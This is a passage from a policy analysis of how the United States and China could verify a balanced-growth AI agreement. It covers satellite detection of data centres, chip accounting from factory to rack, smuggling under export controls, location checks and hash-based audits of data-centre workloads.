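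A comparison also needs access to each side's best models, which developers don't have to release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and it says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Epoch AI found that models with publicly available weights trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. They could be further behind models that developers use only internally. Whether inspectors could test those internal models without learning the developers' secrets is a question about access to data centres.

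Even with full access, sudden progress would be hard to distinguish from noise. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which the rate of AI progress doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one. If the powers ran such a test once per period and treated every alarm as proof of cheating, an agreement between two honest powers would last fewer than three periods on average. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance of catching a real cheat would also have to be at least 63% per period. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to identify cases for further investigation.

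### Measuring an economy from outside

Besides chips and models, the powers would have to measure the factories, mines and robots that would turn AI into wealth and weapons. China publishes economic statistics, but its own officials have doubted them. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that he judged the economy of his province by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

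Satellite images of lights at night provide a check on official growth figures that doesn't depend on government reporting. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), Henderson, Storeygard and Weil found that a 10% increase in a country's light was associated with an increase of about 3% in its output. They recommended giving the lights and the official figures roughly equal weight for countries with the worst statistics, but the lights added little for countries with good statistics.

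Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from such data. Luis Martínez (2022) compared lights with official figures around the world and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. But Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used lights to weight Li's three indicators and concluded that China's growth might be understated. An error as large as Martínez's estimate would be serious under balanced growth. A power that reported doubling every year would actually be growing by 74% a year, and after three years it would be a third smaller than its rival believed.

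Governments have usually exaggerated growth to look successful, but a power under a balanced-growth agreement would have a reason to hide growth and might understate it instead. Night-time lights would be a poor way to detect hidden growth in an automated economy, because robots can work in the dark and research by AI systems gives off almost no light.

Electricity is a better indicator, since chips and robots both need it, but a national total doesn't show who is using the power. CSIS suggests that China could hide a large AI cluster at an aluminium smelter, where high consumption would look normal. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts. At around 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that much power would run more than 500,000 H100s. If the chips replaced the smelter, national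 electricity use would stay the same but aluminium output would fall.

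## What can a power see without its rival's consent?

A power can learn a good deal about its rival's data centres without permission to inspect them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort the ways of checking an AI agreement by whose cooperation they require. Inspections need the consent of the suspected country, and monitoring features inside chips need the cooperation of chipmakers. Wasil and colleagues group the five methods that need neither under national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. All five work because a large AI data centre is a major industrial project that is hard to build without leaving traces.

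### How a large data centre becomes visible

The first traces of a data centre appear before anyone clears land, because the owner has to raise money, order chips, arrange power and hire people. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is planning a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, which could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. These sources gave outsiders more than a year's notice of a plan, which satellites cannot photograph.

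Construction is easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the building of another site in Inner Mongolia, mostly through satellite images. Land clearing began on 8 October 2023. The first building was structurally complete by February 2025 and running by June, 20 months after work began. Analysts could tell it was running from coloured smears over the cooling fans. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. In March 2026 the analysts saw what looked like water vapour condensing above the cooling towers. In May they judged that a second building was running, partly because cars were parked in front of it. A third was running by 18 August, which brought the site to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

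Cooling equipment is a good clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the owner must remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two others: rows of diesel backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories may have one of these features but rarely all three. An analyst needs images with pixels no larger than 50 centimetres to recognise these features, and sharper images to count the fans on a cooling unit. Cleared land and new buildings show up even in the free images, with 10-metre pixels, from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over the same place about every five days, though cloud can spoil the view.

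Satellites can therefore provide more than a year of warning before the first chips at a new site start running. Under Nitze's test, the detection lag could end before the breakout time begins. Expansion at an existing site can be more sudden. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that capacity at a campus run by the Chinese company VNET rose from 21,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 123,000 in December. Satellites had photographed the buildings under construction in February, but a rival would have had to guess which chips would go into them.

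### Converting chips into megawatts

*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server around it. On that assumption 10,000 of them need 10 megawatts, 100,000 need 100 megawatts, and 1 million need 1,000 megawatts, or 1 gigawatt, which would power a city the size of San Diego. The true figure depends on the chips. Dividing Epoch AI's power estimates for particular sites by their computing capacity gives quite different results:

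| Basis | Power per H100-equivalent | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1.0 kW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 0.84 kW | 8 MW | 84 MW | 845 MW |
| Google, Omaha | 1.2 kW | 12 MW | 119 MW | 1,190 MW |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 1.8 kW | 18 MW | 180 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Huawei, Horinger | 2.1 kW | 21 MW | 210 MW | 2,100 MW |

These figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

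Satellite images therefore reveal a site's power much better than its computing capacity. If an analyst wrongly assumed that Horinger's 170 megawatts supplied chips as efficient as those at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, they would estimate Horinger's capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold by late 2028, while its power use grows by only two-thirds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing per megawatt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 megawatts, then at that rate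 the computing that fits in a site below that limit doubles about every two years.

### What each method detects and misses

| Method | What it can detect | How often it can look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling, generators, substations, heat | Every few days at low resolution, on request at high resolution | Chip types, users and most small sites |
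| Energy monitoring | Large, steady electrical loads | Continuously, with access to grid data | Sites with their own power plants |
| Customs data | Imports of chips, equipment and materials | With each recorded shipment | Chips made and used in the same country |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases | With each reported transaction | Payments within the rival's own banking system |
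| Whistleblowers and agents | Plans, purposes and users | Whenever someone talks | Projects whose staff stay silent |

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask. But public thermal sensors are much coarser than ordinary satellite cameras. Those on the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so a 10-megawatt data centre in a 2,000-square-metre building would fill a fifth of one. Military sensors are presumably sharper.

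A steady electricity load can narrow the search for AI data centres, but it can't identify one. Data centres draw power day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Grid records also belong to the utility, so a foreign government would probably have to obtain them by espionage.

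Customs officials might notice a country importing far more AI chips than its known data centres could use. This check works best against a country that depends on imported chips. The Horinger and VNET sites appear to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so import records for finished AI chips would reveal little about either.

The sums are also large. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million and a 100-megawatt site $3.8 billion. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of suspicious activity helped expose an international bribery scheme, and investigators seized more than $100 million. But banks send such reports to their own governments, so Washington can't expect Chinese state banks to report suspicious purchases by the Chinese state.

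People can reveal what a building is for, which the other methods mostly can't. The United States pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers who exposed misconduct at the investment bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million in 2018, after the bank paid $415 million to settle the case. They had legal protection, which someone informing a foreign power about a secret state project would not have.

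In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say they think whistleblower programmes and national intelligence could each become an independent layer of verification, and they treat satellite images as a "less robust" supplement. That makes sense for their question, which is how to check the models, data and code that a country is using. A balanced-growth agreement also has to measure how fast each side is building, and satellites are much better at that. Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how well either whistleblowers or intelligence would work. They also note that third parties would find intelligence hard to check, so an accusation based on a secret source might convince only the government that made it.

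### How small a site can outsiders find?

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, concludes that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state is hiding its sites, the study cannot rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents remain undiscovered.

The first figure comes largely from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample evidently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method might start to fail anywhere in that range. These detections are also weak evidence of how many factories and warehouses the classifier would wrongly flag, and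 a large country has far more of those than data centres.

The study's evidence about cooling supports the 10-megawatt figure. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or a chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

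Cooling is also an imperfect guide to large sites. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

The evidence about hidden sites is much thinner. Epoch AI found that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips then in existence could be traced to the companies that owned them. The study assumes that much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for and sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden site. Below that limit, the study relies on judgement. It describes 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult but not impossible to hide. The effect of active concealment is very uncertain, according to the study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers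 can.

These limits are less worrying for a balanced-growth agreement than they might be for a ban. One undetected site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would add only 0.2% to a declared stock of 5 million. To gain 10%, the first year's excess in the earlier 60:40 example, a power would need 50 such sites or five sites of 100,000. The study does not rule out sites of the larger size. If a fixed amount of computing is enough for a decisive breakthrough, even a single site might matter.

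### What have public inventories found?

Public inventories of data centres are a good test of what outsiders can learn without spies or military satellites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States. By September 2026 the inventory had grown to 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now has 99, but the estimated share on 3 December was only 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%), perhaps because the world was adding capacity almost as fast as Epoch AI could find it.

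The missing half may still be visible. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. A government with more analysts and its own satellites could probably find many of these smaller sites. Such a government could also photograph sites more often. In late October 2026, Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of the VNET campus was nearly six months old. Horinger's estimated capacity had almost doubled in the three months from May to August.

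To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units and their fans. It expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the earlier example of gradual cheating, a 40% error in the estimate of a country's whole stock left only 0.7 years to respond. But if errors at separate sites are independent, they partly cancel out, and the estimate of total power for a country with 25 equally large sites would usually be within about 7% of the true value. Errors that affect every site, such as a wrong assumption about which chips the country uses, would remain in the total.

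Analysts can also misread what they see. Epoch AI's model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) acknowledges that images cannot show the chips but argues that they can be used to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Its studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found that company announcements did not always match what was happening on the ground.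 FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, compared with 10 megawatts in *How to Catch a GPU*, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

An agreement would make the same images more useful. If each power had to declare its large data centres, as the United States and Russia declared their missiles under New START, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever it was computing. The images would only have to show that the building was a large data centre. Wasil and colleagues also suggest a promise not to interfere with remote sensing, like those in nuclear treaties.

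### Do the two powers see each other equally well?

China can learn a lot about American data centres from public documents. Developers need permits, which many local governments publish, and listed companies describe their projects to investors. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports finding 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database. Air quality permits can give the number of backup generators and each one's capacity. Epoch AI has six sources for the power supply at Stargate's Abilene site, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

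Less information is available about Chinese sites. Epoch AI bases its estimates for the VNET campus on satellite images and what it knows about the available chips. It thinks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips there, but labels both claims "speculative".

China publishes some figures. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official national total of 788 exaflops in June 2025. Trivium China (2026), a research firm citing Chinese state media, put Inner Mongolia at 277 exaflops in May 2026, about 17% of the national total. That implies a national total of about 1,630 exaflops, about twice the June 2025 figure if both use the same measure.

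An outsider can compare the provincial figure with the satellite estimates, but the result depends on the precision of the operations counted. The 2025 figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers, and chips can do about twice as many operations a second on less precise 8-bit numbers. If Inner Mongolia's 277 exaflops are also 16-bit, they equal about 280,000 H100s. In May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and VNET totaled 164,000, nearly 60% of that. If they are 8-bit, the whole province has the equivalent of only 140,000 H100s, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for those two sites alone. A treaty would have to specify the measure before anyone could use official figures to check satellite estimates.

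Researchers can also find some military links. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, examined 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88 had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions.

Chinese sites are also easier to see because their less efficient chips draw more power for the same amount of computing. Ten megawatts would run fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, and nearly 12,000 at Colossus 2's. A satellite that missed every site below 10 megawatts could therefore miss more than twice as much computing at an American site as at a Chinese one.

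Even so, China probably sees its rival's large sites more clearly, and with less effort. American openness has limits, since AI companies often keep their agreements to rent computing secret, and Washington could restrict what developers publish. But if the two powers relied only on national technical means, the United States would probably have to accept a larger margin of error than China. That would be a problem because a power that believes it is ahead needs stronger assurance before it agrees to stop racing.

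### When training spreads over many sites

Developers have usually trained each large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training, which divides the work among separate sites, could let many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would need 100 megawatts and be fairly conspicuous. If those chips were split evenly among 20 sites, each site would need only 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellite detection was reliable in Clymer's test.

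There would also be many more places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 5-megawatt site falls between these two thresholds. Nobody could tell from above which sites were working together.

Distributed training does create some new evidence. Twenty sites need more power connections and more local staff than one, and each extra person might talk. The sites also have to send each other some of the training traffic that a single data centre would keep on an internal network outsiders can't observe. Intelligence agencies might notice that traffic, though newer methods are reducing the amount needed.

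CSIS thought the most important factor was how many chips China could gather in one place. If scattered chips can work together almost as well, the national total becomes more important. That total is hard to measure from orbit when many of the chips are in small buildings. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

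## How could the stock of AI chips be counted?

Inspectors could keep accounts of AI chips in much the same way that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of plutonium. The method, called material balance accounting, compares what a country should have with what inspectors find. For chips, the sum for each year would be

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = expected closing stock

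Suppose a power starts the year with 3 million H100-equivalents, makes 2.2 million, imports 300,000, exports 200,000 and retires 300,000. It should end the year with 5 million. If inspectors find only 4.9 million, then 100,000 are missing.

But a 2% error on 5 million chips also comes to 100,000, enough to fill a very large data centre. Suppose the errors in honest accounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100,000 chips, and the other side raises an alarm when more than 200,000 chips appear to be missing. It would then accuse an honest power about 2% of the time. It would catch a power that diverted 200,000 chips half the time, and one that diverted 100,000 only 16% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, a 16% chance of being caught would be enough to deter a patient government from small, steady cheating, but not if 100,000 hidden chips could win a decisive advantage.

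Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Most of the errors would come from bad records. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. In a treaty account, the same mistake would make those 1 million H100-equivalents appear to be missing.

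### Why count chips instead of searching for data centres?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give three reasons to count chips from the factory rather than search for the buildings that house them. First, chips scattered among small sites are hard to find. A government could put 5,000 H100s inside an existing data centre or power them from a military reactor. Second, a search would take in too much. Most of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks. Third, new AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

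Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres. Their argument is strongest for new chips. They concede that a missing chip is hard to distinguish from any other computer part at a distance. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly predicts that if smaller and smaller amounts of compute become dangerous, tracking chips will remain feasible but searching for hidden sites will become hopeless. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

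Counting chips suits balanced growth particularly well, because production figures show how fast each side is growing.

### From the factory to the data centre

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, includes detailed rules for counting chips. MIRI wrote them for a halt to AI development, but most would also work for a balanced-growth agreement.

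Under the draft, monitoring starts in the factories that make two components: logic chips, which do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until someone installs the finished chip in a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The draft's precedent is the INF Treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Thousands of chips would fit in such a vehicle, so inspectors would also need to count chips inside the factory.

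AI chips depend on a few companies, so there are few places to watch. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* considers it infeasible to build a secret factory for leading AI chips today.

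How accurately inspectors can count working chips depends on where on the production line they count. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee that wants tighter export controls on China, cites estimates that only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips come out working, compared with 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An inspector who counted a million unfinished Ascends could therefore expect between 50,000 and 200,000 working ones. Counting after the final tests would avoid this uncertainty.

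Inspectors would also have to count stored parts. TSMC made nearly 3 million chiplets (pieces of a larger processor) for the Chinese company Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. American officials thought Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, 3 million chiplets would last more than seven years, even if each processor used two. Inspectors could check their count against the supply of memory, which every processor needs. The committee cites an estimate that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If Huawei made many more than that, it would have to use imported or stockpiled memory.

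Chipmaking machines determine how many chips a country can make in future, so the MIRI draft requires the United States and China to agree before anyone transfers them. But China already has many of these machines. According to the committee, China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the leading foreign suppliers, and Chinese factories have used second-hand parts to upgrade older ASML machines. A register of machines would therefore need to record what each one can do, and inspectors would have to keep checking for upgrades.

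### Are the chips still there?

Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Countries update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Otherwise a country could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site without creating a discrepancy in the register.

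If a country's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by 25% between updates every 90 days, but only about 8% between monthly updates.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the register instead of all of them. If 2% were missing, a sample of n chips would include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 150 chips. The size of the register makes almost no difference, but the share missing does. If 0.1% were missing, or 5,000 chips out of 5 million, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same probability. Sampling only tests whether registered chips are where they should be, so it can't reveal unregistered ones.

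A serial number on a label is also weak evidence. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. They allegedly used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. Inspectors would therefore want to switch on each sampled chip and have it prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, which H100s and some other chips already contain.

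Between visits, cameras could watch the racks, and tamper-evident seals could show whether anyone had opened a server. According to the MIRI draft, the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

Chips could also report where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers in known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A cheater can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

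This works well for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. Under a balanced-growth agreement, inspectors would need to know whether the chip was in the declared building or a secret one nearby. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 50 kilometres through optical fibre and back, so the landmark would probably have to be inside the data centre. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because another machine could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand such an attack by a capable state, and think it would take at least two years to develop chips that could.

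### Chips made before an agreement

Factory monitoring can't account for the millions of AI chips that already exist, and no authority has tracked them centrally. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that, of the 4.5 million chips Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million belonged to unspecified owners in China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. These chips make the starting count uncertain, and any error in it carries over into every later total.

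The MIRI draft has a plan for finding them, starting with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters to find, in H100-equivalents | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | Owners' reports, satellite images, inspections |
| Day 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians |
| Day 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Sales records, offers to buy or store chips, black market monitoring |
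| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | Offers to buy or store chips, sting operations, black market monitoring |

Large sites can mostly keep running where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips have to move them to a secure site, but can still own them and use them remotely. Governments could also buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. Because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, MIRI expects inspectors to account for most chips quickly, even though most clusters are small and would take longer to find. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters does not fit well with the draft's rule that countries register them within 120 days.

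The plan is more convincing against a reluctant company than against a government that is hiding its own chips. MIRI's main answer is that even a secret state programme probably bought its chips through normal channels at some point, so foreign inspectors could compare samples of sales records with the register. They might also visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. Sales records would be less useful if a state took chips directly from a domestic manufacturer and controlled the manufacturer's books. Governments would also have time to hide chips during the negotiations, so MIRI wants them to start tracking large clusters before an agreement takes effect.

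Some critics think searching for old chips is pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That is a good answer for a ban on superintelligence, but the critics' objection is stronger under balanced growth. A fixed number of hidden chips distorts the ratio between the powers' stocks less as the total grows, and old chips wear out or become obsolete within several years.

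### How well does tracking work now?

American export controls are the closest thing to a practical test, and so far the results are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Evidence from indictments and investigative reporting accounts for nearly 300,000, equal to about a quarter of what China had made or acquired legally.

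These figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources, and between 1.5 million and 2.8 million in total. The top of that range is about 50% above the median. In the earlier 60:40 example, a 50% error would have hidden the smaller power's cheating until the two powers were equal.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, or fewer if it also covered the rest of the server. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs offices classify goods. A treaty could require both the exporting and importing countries to record every shipment.

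Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reports that as of July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is responsible for enforcement, was struggling with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar says would not fully close the shortfall. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that money would equip a data centre of about 12 megawatts. Avellar therefore recommends cheap location checks for most chips, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. However, location checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and a cheat could use AI to fake a video inspection.

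Location checks have become a political issue in Washington. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to know where their advanced chips are, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In November, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, reported that the Senate was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. The bill would help officials locate a diverted chip but would not let them disable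 it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a tiny share of the world stock, which had already passed 20 million. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rules or punish companies that break them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

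An agreement should track chips better than export controls do in some ways. Export controls have to work without China's cooperation, whereas a treaty would oblige China to declare its stock and admit inspectors. But a treaty would also have to withstand cheating by a government, which could command factories, customs offices and security services. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips without that power.

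### What would each side need to see?

Washington knows least about Chinese chip production. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, American officials who want to check where a chipmaking machine ended up need Beijing's permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel escort them on the visit. The wait for permission would give a factory ample time to prepare. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington also needs cloud companies to identify their customers, because otherwise it can't know how China is using compute. ChinaTalk hopes the government has a credible secret estimate of China's compute.

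Beijing would have more public information but a much larger stock to check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, slightly more than the median estimate of China's entire stock at the end of 2025. A 5% error in counting one American supplier's shipments for one quarter would be 100,000 H100-equivalents. If both sides had to report their stocks to within the same percentage, the side with more chips could hide more of them, so Beijing might insist on an absolute limit on the error.

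Many of the relevant factories and data centres are in other countries. Beijing would want inspectors at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory. The MIRI draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. South Korea would have to open its memory factories too, and the Netherlands would have to share ASML's sales records.

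Chips that one country uses in another should be counted only once. The House committee cites a report that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. Malaysia would know where the chips are, Nvidia who first bought them and the cloud company who uses them, so a complete record would need information from all three. Governments have begun to collect some of it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an American rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to export chips to a data centre in any country if the centre will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

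These measures mainly give information to Washington and its partners. Fleet Intelligence supports audits by the US Commerce Department, and Beijing would be as unlikely to trust an American company's tool as Washington would be to trust one from Huawei. Scher and Thiergart propose a separate security processor that both sides could examine. It would be sealed in with the AI chip so that tampering would destroy the chip. They estimate that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity and fit to existing chips, which inspectors would first have to find.

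## How could work inside declared data centres be checked?

Even a perfect register of AI chips wouldn't show what they are used for. The same data centre can be used to serve customers in the morning, train a stronger model in the afternoon and plan military operations at night. Suppose that under a 60:40 agreement the larger power has 6 million H100-equivalents and the smaller has 4 million. If the larger power uses 20% of its chips for AI research and the smaller uses 60%, the smaller has twice as much research compute, 2.4 million H100-equivalents against 1.2 million, even though the register is accurate.

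Whether this breaks the agreement depends on the terms. A limit on total chips would allow it. But the powers might also want limits on research or military use, or at least some warning that a rival is about to gain a large lead in software. They would have to check workloads to get either.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking four claims: that the operator ran the workloads it declared, that those workloads followed the rules, that the declared data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch a false record 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a cheat would build a hidden data centre, and excellent checks on records would do little to stop it.

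### One round of checking

An operator can't just hand its records to a foreign inspector, because they contain its models, its customers' data and perhaps state secrets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose using hashes to commit an operator to its records without revealing them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing any part of the file produces a different hash. An inspector who holds the hash can't work out the file from it, but can detect whether the operator later substitutes another file.

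One round would go as follows:

1. Network taps, devices attached to every cable between the data centre and the outside world, compute hashes of all the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, and both sides note the time.
2. The operator stores the original data and a record of how it produced each output.
3. Some time later, the inspector picks a sample of the hashes.
4. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which confirms the hashes, runs the computations again and compares the outputs.
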